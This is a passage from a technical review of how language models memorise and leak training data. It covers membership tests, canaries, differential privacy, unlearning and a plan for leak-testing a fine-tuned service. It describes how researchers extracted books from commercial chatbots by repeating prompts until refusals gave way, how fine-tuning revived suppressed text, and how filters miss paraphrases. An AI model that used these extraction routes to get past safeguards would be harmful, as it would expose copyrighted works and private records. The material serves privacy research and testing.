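Some earlier papers reported much better results on pre-trained models, but many of their benchmarks were flawed. The WikiMIA benchmark treated Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. The two sets describe different events in different words, so a test can separate them by age. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Debeshee Das and colleagues in which a classifier that only counted words, without using the language model, detected 94.7% of the members at a 5% false-positive rate. That was far better than the best membership test published for the benchmark.

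Matching the dates doesn't always remove the problem. Some benchmarks take members and non-members from the same collection but delete non-members that overlap with the training data. The members don't go through the same filter, so the two groups end up different. On some of these benchmarks, a word-counting classifier told them apart with an AUC of up to 0.86.

Wang and colleagues avoid these differences by using a checkpoint saved partway through training. If the developer shuffled the data before training, the text before and after the checkpoint comes from the same distribution, and only the earlier text can have influenced the checkpoint. On their split for the Pythia models, classifiers without access to the model had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505. None of six published membership tests beat chance by a statistically significant margin on any model from 70 million to 2.8 billion weights.

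Each of those AUCs had an uncertainty of about ±0.025, so the experiment could have missed a very small effect. Banaei and colleagues, with almost five times as many documents, measured AUCs of 0.519 for plain loss and 0.566 for the best test without a reference model. Even so, none of these tests detected more than 1.6% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. Wang and colleagues did not run the full likelihood-ratio test because its reference models require so much computation, so their result does not contradict that of Hayes and colleagues.

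Before scoring a model, a tester can train a simple classifier to tell the proposed members from the proposed non-members by their text alone. If the classifier succeeds, the groups differ in some way unrelated to the model's training, and the membership results will be unreliable. If it fails, a subtler difference may still remain.

### Whether a membership test can prove use

Banaei and colleagues describe a body of work in which researchers argue that membership tests fail on large pre-trained models, or that nobody can show that they work. The second claim matters most to someone who wants to prove that a developer used a text, because they have to show that the test would rarely flag the text if the developer had not used it. Estimating this false-positive rate requires knowing how models trained without the text behave, but the claimant usually has only one finished model, whose training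 data is secret. The claimant can use other texts as examples of what the model was not trained on, but a novelist's newer book differs in date and subject, and the developer may have used the novelist's older books too.

A claimant who lacks the ideal reference model may be able to train a substitute if the original model's data and training recipe are public, as OLMo's are. Banaei and colleagues tried a reference model trained on OLMo's official data in a different order, and it kept 92% of the ideal reference's advantage over guessing. For a closed model, only the developer could train a comparable reference. Even with the ideal reference, the test detected few of the documents that occurred only once in the training data.

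Another reply is to test a whole collection. A small improvement that is invisible in one document becomes clear in the average of many. The number of matched pairs needed depends on the reference model:

| Reference model | AUC for one document | Matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a collection |
|---|---|---|
| Published checkpoint from before the training stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| Same data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
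| Same data and order, without the inserted documents | 0.767 | 13 |

These numbers apply to a test with a 5% false-positive rate and a properly matched non-member for every document. Banaei and colleagues compared non-members from StackExchange with 13 scientific papers that they had never inserted into the training data, and the test wrongly identified the papers as members in more than 99.9% of trials. Training on many scientific papers had improved the model's predictions for other scientific papers, and including any one paper improved the predictions for that paper by less. Testing a larger collection would only make this false conclusion look more certain.

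A claimant can instead rely on reproduction, using the conformal test to show that the model gives the text a higher probability than chance would plausibly explain. This works only for text the model has strongly memorised, and it also requires matched controls. The argument against proof therefore seems right for the hardest case, a single ordinary document that appeared once in the training data of a closed model. It is much weaker if the claimant prepared for the test before training.

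### Canaries

A developer can prepare for such tests by adding canaries, which are made-up records, to the training data. For example, an insurer that wants to know whether fine-tuning will make a model memorize its customers' reference numbers could write fictional claim notes in its usual style and end each with a random six-digit number. It would insert some notes once and others several times, keep a list of what it inserted, and train the model as usual. It would then give the model each note up to the number and rank every possible six-digit ending by the probability the model assigns to it.

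The exposure score turns the rank of the true number into a measure of leakage. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, gives the formula:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

With a million possible numbers, a canary ranked first has an exposure of 19.9, one ranked 1,000th has 10.0, and one ranked 500,000th has 1. Exposure rises by one point each time the rank halves.

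If the model never trained on the canary, the canary's number has a one in 1,000 chance of ranking in the top 1,000, because it was drawn at random. This holds even if the model rates some numbers as much more likely than others. The test therefore has a known false-positive rate, which other membership tests lack, and it needs no reference model. An author could use the same idea by writing 1,000 interchangeable versions of a sentence, publishing one at random, and keeping the rest private. Savine, who fine-tuned Llama 2 on reports of drug side effects, instead used an existing document as the canary. This design is weaker because a real sentence has no definite set of equally likely alternatives.

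A secret with high exposure can still be hard for users to extract, because a number could rank first out of a million while having a probability of only one in 10,000.

Low exposure is harder to interpret. A cleaning program may have deleted the canaries before training, or training may never have required the model to predict the secret, a factor that mattered in the experiments by Schwarzschild and colleagues. Inserting a few canaries so often that the model is almost certain to store them helps. If those also have low exposure, the insertion or the scoring probably failed.

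Real records may leak more than canaries do, even when the canaries were planted successfully. A customer's number might occur in twenty letters while each canary occurs once, or the canaries might appear early in training and their effect might fade. Very artificial canaries are especially risky because Banaei and colleagues found that scores for random tokens and model-generated text were unstable between training runs. The number of canaries also limits the conclusion. If none of 20 independent canaries shows any leakage, the true rate for similar records could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. A null result therefore cannot replace differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one record can change the model.

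### Filtering false extractions

Testers can also use membership scores to check text a model has already produced. Someone who has only the beginning of a training record can use the model to generate several continuations, but then has to guess which, if any, is the real one. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, tested whether membership scores improve this guess. They gave GPT-Neo 1.3B, an open model, the first 50 tokens of 1,000 training sequences and generated 20 continuations for each.

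Choosing the most probable continuation gave the right answer for 50.8% of the sequences. The best membership score raised this only to 51.0%, so nearly half of the apparent extractions were false.

The scores were more useful for deciding which of the chosen continuations to accept. The best score measures how much the true beginning raises the probability of the continuation. It separated true from false extractions with an AUC of 0.879, compared with 0.826 for plain probability. At a threshold that accepted 5% of the false extractions, it accepted 40.9% of the true ones. Out of 1,000 sequences, that would leave about 208 true extractions and 25 false ones, so about 89% of the accepted extractions would be true. Plain probability would do almost as well, keeping about 189 true extractions with the same number of false ones.

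These AUCs are much higher than those on the clean benchmarks, but the task is also easier. The beginning of each sequence is already known to come from the training data, and the false cases are the model's own wrong guesses rather than real documents that the developer left out of training. A high score here is therefore not evidence that the same test could tell whether an arbitrary document was used in training.

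Al Sahili and colleagues repeated the experiment with two small models fine-tuned on emails from the energy company Enron. The models correctly completed 33.5% and 44.8% of the phone numbers that occurred in only one training example, although training passed over each example three times. Plain probability separated correct numbers from wrong ones with AUCs of 0.906 and 0.913. The more elaborate score did slightly better on one model and worse on the other, so a tester who has the output probabilities gains little from a more complicated score.

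## Testing a deployed service for leaked text and personal data

Many commercial services return only text, without the output probabilities that the most sensitive tests require. An outside tester has to ask such a service for training data and judge the reply. Even if the reply contains no training data, the model may have stored some.

### What the service hides

The prefix–suffix test works because a base model continues whatever text it receives. A model with chat training usually answers the text or refuses, so it can fail the test even if it has memorized the text. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on Llama 3.1 405B, which was released in both versions. By a lenient measure, the base model reproduced up to 92% of a book's words, and the chat version between 10.5% and 24.5%. After the researchers fine-tuned the chat version on novels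 by Haruki Murakami, the figure rose to between 49.7% and 80.3% for books by other authors. Fine-tuning on Murakami's novels could not have added the text of those books, so much of it must already have been in the weights.

A service may also block memorised text after the model has generated it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, often returned an empty reply with a notice that it had stopped a recitation. Refusals may be inconsistent. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later complied with an identical one.

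Outside testers usually don't know what was in the training data, so they need another way to show that a reply came from it. Milad Nasr and colleagues faced this problem in their 2023 paper *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. According to Ahmed and colleagues, a repetitive prompt made ChatGPT 3.5 print training text unrelated to the prompt. Nasr and colleagues compared the output with a large collection of text that the developer had probably used, and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. The longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters. This method gives few false positives, but it misses memorised text that isn't in the collection, such as private records.

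### Books from four commercial services

Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract 13 books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. Eleven of the books were in copyright in the United States. The researchers mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily, so their results do not show how much of an average book these services could reproduce.

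In the opening phase, the researchers gave a service the first words of a book and asked it to continue word for word. They moved on to the continuation phase only if one unbroken run of matching words covered at least 60% of the text they had held back from the opening sentences. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied immediately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first and complied only after repeated attempts, usually far more for GPT-4.1. In the continuation phase, the researchers repeatedly asked the service to go on, without giving it any more of the book. They stopped when the service refused, returned an error or printed a closing phrase such as "THE END", or when they reached the limit on requests.

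An exact comparison of a whole book would fail at the first changed word, while a count of every shared phrase would include ordinary English. Ahmed and colleagues therefore developed a measure called near-verbatim recall. A program finds runs of words that occur in both the book and the output, in the same order. It joins runs that are at most two words apart and discards any result shorter than 20 words. It then joins the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words, and keeps only passages with at least 100 matching words. The gaps must have nearly the same length in both texts, which makes it unlikely that the program will join unrelated passages. The score is

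near-verbatim recall = matching words in the kept passages / words in the book

Words inside the gaps do not count as matches. The measure can miss real extraction when a service paraphrases part of a passage or prints passages in the wrong order. For example, if a service reproduces 60 words, paraphrases the next 30 and reproduces another 60, the program discards both runs, although each is longer than the usual 50-token minimum. However, the measure also does not count a good imitation as extraction. GPT-4.1 scored zero on *A Game of Thrones*, although it wrote scenes with the right characters and events.

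| Result | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-verbatim recall, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 95.8% | 4.0% | 76.8% | 70.3% |
| Longest passage from that book, in words | 6,658 | 821 | 9,070 | 6,337 |
| Longest passage, *The Hobbit* | 8,835 | 205 | 571 | 1,816 |
| Longest passage, *Frankenstein* | 8,732 | 474 | 448 | 275 |
| Longest passage, *A Game of Thrones* | 1,091 | 0 | 138 | 836 |
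| Continuation requests, *Harry Potter* | 480 | 31 | 171 | 52 |
| Cost of those requests | $119.97 | $1.37 | $2.44 | $8.16 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, and at least 32% of three other books. Most experiments recovered 10% or less, but a low percentage of a long book can still be a lot of text. Grok 3's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* was about 3,700 words.

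GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of *Harry Potter*. When the researchers restarted from the openings of later chapters and retried refused requests after a delay, they could extract memorised text that the main experiment had missed. The 4.0% is therefore the amount one procedure recovered, and the model may have memorised much more.

*The Duchess War* and the control, *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, both failed the opening phase on all four services. The control is a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training data ended. Because it never reached the continuation phase, the experiment did not measure how often long outputs match an unseen book by chance. The argument against chance therefore depends on the length of the passages. It is very strong for thousands of matching words, and even the 138-word passage from *A Game of Thrones* is more than three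 times the usual minimum length.

The table cannot be used to rank the services because Ahmed and colleagues chose different settings for each one and mostly reported the run that recovered the most text. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, changing two settings greatly affected how much of *Harry Potter* the model reproduced, so a test with a single configuration could have missed most of the leak.

The researchers notified the four providers on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By 29 November, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat interface, though possibly for unrelated reasons. The procedure still worked on some of the systems on 9 December. The figures apply to those services in 2025, and newer models require new tests.

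### Fine-tuning can reveal older memorisation

Fine-tuning a model may also bring back text that the original developer's chat training had suppressed. Cooper describes an earlier experiment in which Javier Rando and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's interface and then extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose in an author's style, a task a commercial writing assistant might also need to do. They tested the models on 81 books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Models fine-tuned only on Murakami's novels reproduced passages by other authors, some more than 460 words long. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had reproduced no more than 26 consecutive words from any of the 81 books. The long passages are strong evidence that the models had memorised them during earlier training.

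Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels had a similar effect, while machine-written stories had much less. Liu and colleagues suggest that Woolf's novels, which were probably in the original training data, reactivated what the models had learned from that data. They made this comparison on only one book, *The Handmaid's Tale*. Liu and colleagues described the result for machine-written text as "near-zero extraction" in their ICML conference abstract, but they make a weaker claim in the current version. The stronger wording is reasonable only for long passages from GPT-4o, whose longest run stayed at 18 words. Cooper points out that, in the paper's results, Gemini and DeepSeek still produced runs of 64 and 90 words after training on the machine-written stories.

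The paper's headline claim, that models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, is much weaker evidence of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues list the paper among studies that report extraction from short matches without a matched comparison, and Cooper, who also co-wrote the study of the four services, explains the objections in a separate critique. The coverage measure pools 100 outputs for each excerpt of 300 to 500 words, and counts a word in the book as covered if it falls within a matching five-word run in any output. A book can therefore reach 90% from scattered fragments. Near-verbatim recall requires passages of at least 100 matching words in the right order, so the 85–90% here is not comparable with the 95.8% for Claude.

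Cooper's other main objection is that a model could assemble short matches from the words in the plot summaries. For 24 of the 243 book-model pairs, measured coverage was 20–51% even though no single output contained more than 20 consecutive words from the excerpt it was meant to reproduce. Cooper wanted the researchers to repeat the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained.

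Three analyses in the current version bear on these objections, but none of them is the control Cooper asked for.

Testers can sort the matches by length. When the test books were by authors outside the fine-tuning data, matches covered an average of 48.5% of the text. Runs of five to nine words made up 76.6% of the covered text, while runs of at least 50 words made up only 5.6%, or about 3% of the full text. Results varied widely between books. With GPT-4o, runs of at least 50 words covered 68.9% of *Coraline*.

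Another analysis compares books with outputs that the models wrote for unrelated books. Average coverage was 11.1%, about a third of the 35.2% average for tests on the fine-tuning author's own books and a quarter of the 48.5%. It was also higher than the 7.4% that GPT-4o scored on the real test books before fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning increases chance matches. The true baseline could be higher than 11.1%, because the summaries of unrelated books could not supply words from the book being scored.

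The last analysis checks whether summaries that share more words with an excerpt lead to longer matches. Across 73,170 pairs of excerpts and models, all the correlations were within 0.09 of zero. However, the researchers used only the longest match for each excerpt, and Cooper does not attribute the long matches to the summaries, so this check does not resolve the dispute about short matches.

The evidence that fine-tuning can reveal long memorised passages is therefore good, but the 85–90% figure does not measure the share of a book that a model has memorised. Cooper also estimates that the outputs for GPT-4o alone cost at least $11,500. The researchers needed the books to write the summaries, so the experiment does not show what a casual user without a copy could obtain.

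Of GPT-4o's runs of more than 20 words, 39.9% came from a different excerpt than the one described in the prompt. An insurer that asks about one claimant should therefore search the answer for text from every claim file, not only that claimant's.

### Personal data in fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning on private records creates a more direct risk. Al Sahili and colleagues' email models correctly completed at least a third of the phone numbers that appeared in only one training example. Leaks from medical records are harder to measure because some of the facts in them are easier to guess than phone numbers.

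Savine studied which fine-tuning choices increase memorisation, using adapters for Llama 2 trained on the reports of drug side effects. The adapters used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

new matrix = W + B × A

The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 8 has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 trainable weights, compared with about 16.8 million in the original matrix. Even adapters this small can memorise training text. Savine found that memorisation increased with rank, but more slowly at higher ranks.

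Adapting the value and output matrices, which affect what information the model passes on from earlier tokens, also led to more memorisation than adapting the query and key matrices, which affect which earlier tokens it uses. Two adapters trained on the same hospital notes could therefore leak different amounts. Savine found that the fine-tuned model reproduced more of the text it could predict well, but such text is easier to produce even without memorisation.

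These results do not give a leakage rate for patient records. Savine's chosen canary, a report of two cases of serotonin syndrome, appears to be the abstract of a journal article, which might have been in Llama 2's pretraining data. Private notes may also be more repetitive, because hospital staff often copy text from one visit to the next.

### Telling a leaked fact from a guess

If a hospital's model says that a patient has diabetes and the patient does, the answer may still be a guess. Diabetes is common, and the prompt may mention a drug that doctors prescribe for it. Savine gives a definition, from earlier work, that separates the two possibilities:

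memorisation of a record = average performance on it after training with the record − average performance after training without it

A correct guess should be about equally likely with or without the record in the training data, so comparing the average results of models trained with and without it cancels out the effect of guessing. Few organisations can train enough models to calculate both averages, but they can approximate the comparison by asking the same questions about patients whose records they kept out of training. They can also ask the base model the same questions. If the base model already names a politician's illness correctly because it was trained on news reports, a correct answer after fine-tuning is not evidence that the hospital's records leaked.

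Suppose the fine-tuned model gives the right diagnosis for 180 of 1,000 patients in its training data and 150 of 1,000 patients outside it. The difference is 3 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 3.3 points, so it could be due to chance. If the hospital had tested only patients in the training data, it might have reported 180 leaked diagnoses.

Far fewer correct answers are needed to show a leak when the test asks for random identifiers. If each patient has a random eight-digit number and the model gives one answer per patient, the chance of guessing even one number correctly across 1,000 patients is about 1 in 100,000. A single correct answer would therefore be strong evidence of a leak, if the number was not in the prompt or in a document the service could consult. Numbers issued in sequence are weaker evidence, because a model could guess a new patient's number from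 others issued at about the same time.

The number must also belong to the person the model names. Suppose an insurer has 50,000 customers with different seven-digit reference numbers, and its model generates 1,000 random numbers in the same format. About five will match a real customer by chance. An automatic search of the customer database would flag all five, although the model had leaked nothing. A match is much less likely to be chance if the model also gives the correct customer's name.

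Scoring for other personal facts has to balance missed leaks against false matches. Savine lists several methods, including matching keywords, matching exact wording and asking another language model whether the output rephrases the record. A keyword search that looks only for "seropositive" might miss "his HIV test came back positive". A model that judges paraphrases could catch it, but might also accept a vague statement that fits many patients. A tester should have the control answers scored in the same way, by a person or program that doesn't know which patients were in the training data.

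### A test plan for a fine-tuned service

An insurer can prepare the best controls before it fine-tunes the model. It should hold out a random sample of claimants, with all the documents about them, and remove near-copies of those documents from the training data. It can also plant canaries (made-up secrets) in the training data and keep a list of unused ones in the same format. If the service returns only text, the tester cannot rank all the possible secrets by probability, but can check whether the planted canaries appear in the output more often than the unused ones.

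| Data under test | Control | Evidence of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Random reference numbers | Numbers of reserved claimants and unused canaries | The correct number for the named person |
| Passages from claim files | Passages from reserved files | A match of at least 50 tokens that is rare among the controls |
| Diagnoses and other facts a model could guess | The same questions about reserved claimants, also put to the base model | Clearly higher accuracy than for the controls |
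| Books and web text from the base model's training | Similar text published after that training ended | Long matches that do not occur with the controls |

The insurer should choose the claimants for the main test at random, because it cannot estimate an overall leakage rate from hand-picked cases. It can also test a group of high-risk records, such as those that mention rare diseases or contain often-repeated numbers, and report those results separately.

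For each claimant, the tester could ask an ordinary staff question, request a specific detail, and supply the beginning of a document. The controls must receive the same prompts. It is best to develop the prompts and settings on a small separate sample and fix them before the main test. Otherwise, a tester who tries many versions and reports only the most successful one may mistake a chance result for a leak.

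The insurer should first test the model alone, without access to the claim files. If the document store is on, a correct reference number might come from a retrieved file instead of the weights. The insurer should then repeat the test on the complete service with its usual system prompt, filters and documents, because that is what staff will use. In the second test, the tester should use accounts with different permissions to check whether employees can obtain files they are not allowed to open. Each request should start a new conversation, so that the model cannot reuse information from an earlier answer.

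A reasonable initial test might use 500 claimants from the training data and 500 reserved ones, with three types of prompt and 20 attempts at each per claimant, for a total of 60,000 requests. If none of the 500 training claimants' data appears, the insurer can say with 95% confidence that the same test would expose fewer than about 0.6% of the claimants in the group it sampled from. This result does not cover longer attacks or other prompts.

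The test provides much weaker evidence about any one claimant. With 60 attempts and no leak, the tester can rule out only leak probabilities above about 5% per attempt, averaged over the three prompts, by the formula for repeated attempts. The insurer could send another 60,000 requests about 20 high-risk claimants, with 3,000 attempts for each. If there were no leaks about a claimant, the tester could rule out probabilities above about 0.1% for that person. The first test is better for estimating how many people a leak might affect, and the second is better for finding rare leaks about particular people.

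Refusals, blocked replies and technical errors should not count as clean answers. The tester should later rerun a sample of the prompts that produced them and report how often the result changes. A refusal that names the person's condition is also a leak.

The test record should include:

- the date, model version, adapter settings, system prompt and state of the filters and document store
- how the tester chose the claimants and controls, and how many of each there were
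- every prompt and complete answer, with the decoding settings and number of attempts
- the scoring rules, any changes to them, and the results for both training claimants and controls
- all refusals, errors and unsuccessful runs, together with the total cost

These records may contain leaked personal data, so the insurer should encrypt them, limit who can read them and set a date for deleting them. It should keep the prompts and the reserved claimants out of later training data so it can repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the system prompt or the filters.

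## Reducing leakage and deciding whether the remainder is acceptable

A model cannot store a record that it never trains on, so leaks are easiest to prevent before training. Later measures take more effort or give less protection.

### Removing duplicates and personal data

Because repetition increases memorisation, developers remove duplicates from their training data. A program finds exact copies by comparing long runs of tokens and near copies by counting the short phrases that two documents share, then keeps one version. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee et al., 2022) reports that one 61-word sentence appeared more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web text. Models trained on the deduplicated data produced memorised text about ten times less often. They were also at least as accurate and needed fewer training steps, so deduplication has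 little drawback beyond the computing needed for the search. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) reports that models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once.

Deduplication does not protect a record that occurs only once, such as the phone numbers that Al Sahili and colleagues' email models completed. A developer can also undo it by accident. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a training mixture that samples some sources more heavily than others, so one document can appear up to seven times. Making several passes over the data has a similar effect. An insurer should therefore count copies in the text the model will train on, not in the source files.

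A program that removes personal data finds email addresses and reference numbers by matching patterns, and finds names and postal addresses with a trained classifier. It replaces each with a placeholder or an invented value. If it catches 99% of the 200,000 identifiers in a set of claim files, 2,000 remain, probably those in unusual formats. The insurer can estimate the miss rate by having people mark every identifier in a random sample of files before the program runs, then counting how many it misses.

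Removing every identifier may still leave people recognisable. A claim file without a name can identify the only vet in a village by her job, her injury and the date of her accident. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies which found that simple anonymisation gives too little protection. Removing identifiers also prevents the model from answering questions about a particular claimant, although the service can look up the file when an authorised employee asks.

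### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the trained model. The usual method, DP-SGD, modifies the ordinary training step. For each example, it computes a gradient g, which is the change to the weights that would most quickly reduce the model's loss on that example. It then clips the gradient, shrinking it if it is longer than a fixed limit C:

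clipped gradient = g × min(1, C / length of g)

The program adds up the clipped gradients of a batch, adds random noise with standard deviation σ × C to the total for each weight, and updates the model with the result. An example containing a rare account number may have a very large gradient because the model predicts the number badly. After clipping, the example can't change the total by more than C, and the noise obscures a change of that size. Another program, called a privacy accountant, calculates the total privacy loss over all the training steps from σ, the number of steps and each example's chance of being in a batch.

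The accountant reports two numbers, ε and δ. Suppose that the training sets D and D′ are identical except that only D contains a particular record. For any set S of possible trained models, the guarantee is

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

and the same inequality holds with D and D′ exchanged. Now let S be all the models for which an attacker's membership test would say that the record was in the training data. The probability on the left is then the test's detection rate, and the one on the right is its false-positive rate:

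detection rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 2, a negligible δ and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no test can detect more than about 0.74% of the records. This limit holds even if the attacker has the weights and every other record in the training data, and it also applies to attacks not yet invented.

The protection is weaker for someone the attacker already suspects is in the training data. Evidence from the model can multiply the odds of membership by at most e², or about 7.4 (ignoring δ). An attacker who thinks there is a 1% chance that a patient's record was in a clinic's training data could become at most 7% sure, but one who starts at 50% could reach 88%.

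Ordinary training may already keep detection of typical text below the limit that differential privacy would guarantee. At a 1% false-positive rate, differential privacy with ε = 2 limits detection to 7.4%, while the simpler test by Banaei and colleagues detected only 3.8% of documents that an ordinary model had seen once. The guarantee matters more for exceptions such as the StackExchange posts, of which they detected 52.0%.

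### What VaultGemma protects

Google pre-trained VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, entirely with differential privacy. Sinha and colleagues set σ to 0.61 and trained for 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences in each batch. They needed such large batches because every weight receives noise. The combined length of the noise is about 0.61 × √10⁹ times C, or roughly 19,000 times C, whereas a batch of 1,000 examples could contribute at most 1,000 times C. Training ran on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips, and the team shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens to reduce the computation that the large batches required.

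The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document fills several sequences, and two copies of the same sequence count as separate units. If a fact occurs in k sequences, the guarantee for all of them together replaces ε with kε. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the upper limit on the detection rate rises from 0.74% for one sequence to 5.5% for two and 40% for three. For four, the formula gives more than 100%, so the guarantee no longer provides useful protection. Actual leakage may be far below these limits.

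A useful model has to learn facts that many sequences repeat, such as the capital of France. The procedure does not distinguish such a fact from a customer's phone number that occurs in forty letters. An insurer could instead make the claimant the protected unit by grouping all the sequences about one person and clipping their combined gradient. For the same ε, it would need more noise relative to what the model learns, or many more claimants. A letter that names two people would also need special treatment, because it belongs in both groups.

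Sinha and colleagues measured memorisation by running the prefix–suffix test on about a million training samples, with 50 tokens in each part. They found no exact matches and no continuations within a 10% edit distance, although every earlier Gemma model they tested had detectable memorisation. If the samples were independent, the true rate for text sampled this way would be below about three in a million, at 95% confidence. Computing exact generation probabilities would be a stricter check.

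Applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning takes much less computation, but it protects only the fine-tuning data. Sinha and colleagues point out that personal data the base model has already memorised stays in the weights. An insurer that describes such a model as private should say which data is protected.

Errors in the code can also invalidate the guarantee. A developer may calculate ε correctly for the intended procedure, but the program may not follow that procedure. For example, it may clip the average gradient of a batch instead of each example's gradient. If a tester detects planted canaries clearly more often than the formula allows, the program does not provide the claimed guarantee, although a lower detection rate does not prove that it does.

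### The cost in wrong answers

VaultGemma is much less capable than a recent model of the same size. The first three rows of the table come from Sinha and colleagues. For the last two rows, Ramesh and colleagues asked each model to write Wikipedia articles and measured the percentage of factual claims that the real articles supported.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
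| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Supported claims, articles on AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Supported claims, articles on science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

GPT-2 did about as well as VaultGemma on the science articles, even though its training data ended before any of them existed.

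VaultGemma and Gemma 3 also differ in training recipe and architecture, so the gap between them can't be attributed to privacy alone. Ramesh and colleagues therefore included Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data as VaultGemma. It scored 49.4 on AI and 50.3 on science, but it has about twice as many weights as VaultGemma. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the noise, though both suggest that it is large.

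Fine-tuning gives clearer evidence because every run can start from the same model. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J 6B, an open-weight model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. On AI topics that were new to the model, 37.7% of its claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 33.8% after private fine-tuning at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The original model scored 32.9%, so fine-tuning at ε = 8 produced no measurable gain in knowledge. Private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage what the model already knew.

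Another language model judged whether the source supported these claims, and its verdicts often differed from those of human annotators. But the annotators also found the same pattern. In a group of articles that the automatic judge had scored highly, they found support for 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the claims from the model with ε = 16.

Ramesh and colleagues attribute the errors partly to flatter probability distributions, because noise spreads probability over more tokens, including wrong ones. A developer may not notice these errors from the average loss, since the private models often predicted the test text better than the ordinary model while stating fewer correct facts. An insurer that adopts private fine-tuning may therefore leak less data but misstate more policy terms, so it needs to test the accuracy of the answers as well as the leakage.

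In a separate experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none of them, even when each fact appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes, or 900 times in total. This does not mean that differential privacy protects any fact with fewer than 900 exposures, because the experiment used a small model and only five facts at each frequency, and VaultGemma learned some common facts at ε = 2 with much larger batches.

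### Unlearning

A customer may ask the insurer to erase her data after the model has trained on it. The sure way to do this is to delete her records and retrain from a checkpoint that was never trained on them. For a large base model, this can mean repeating months of training. If the insurer kept its fine-tuning in an adapter, it can delete the adapter and train a new one without them, which takes far less computation.

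Unlearning methods try to remove unwanted text from a model without retraining the model from scratch. A common method reverses the usual training adjustment to make that text less probable, while continuing ordinary training on other text to preserve the model's general ability. Another trains the model to refuse questions about the subject or give a neutral answer. Both methods can make the text less probable after the prompts used during unlearning while leaving the information in the weights.

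In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested whether "unlearned" models still held the facts they were supposed to have forgotten. They fine-tuned the models on some of those facts, then asked about others that nobody could infer from the first group. The models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. Since the fine-tuning data did not contain the answers, most of the information must have survived. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning similarly brought back text that chat training had suppressed.

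Deeb and Roger also warn that unlearning may look more robust when the model learned the information in a short fine-tuning stage. A method that works on the insurer's claim files may therefore fail on text from the base model's training.

To check unlearning, a tester should compare the exact probabilities that the model assigns to the removed records with those from a model that never trained on them, then fine-tune copies of both models on similar records and measure again. If the probabilities rise much more in the unlearned model, the method probably only suppressed the text. Removal also should not make the text unusually improbable, because anyone with the checkpoints from before and after unlearning could compare their probabilities and find out which records the developer tried to erase.

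### Output filters

An output filter checks the answer after the model has generated it. The simplest version keeps an index of short runs of tokens from the protected text and blocks any answer that contains one. It takes little compute, and a developer can add it to a finished service without retraining the model.

A filter that blocks only exact matches misses passages that have been translated or that differ by a word, punctuation or layout. Daphne Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that stopped every verbatim match, and reported in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2023) that it still let memorised information through. Small changes to the style of the prompt were enough to extract the information, and sometimes the original prompt worked. A filter that looks for runs of 50 tokens will not catch a seven-digit reference number. A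 shorter minimum would catch more leaks but also block standard phrases and legitimate quotations.

For short identifiers, the insurer could block every number in its reference format unless it appears in a document the employee has permission to read. This would be safer than checking against a list of real customers, because blocking only real numbers would reveal which ones exist.

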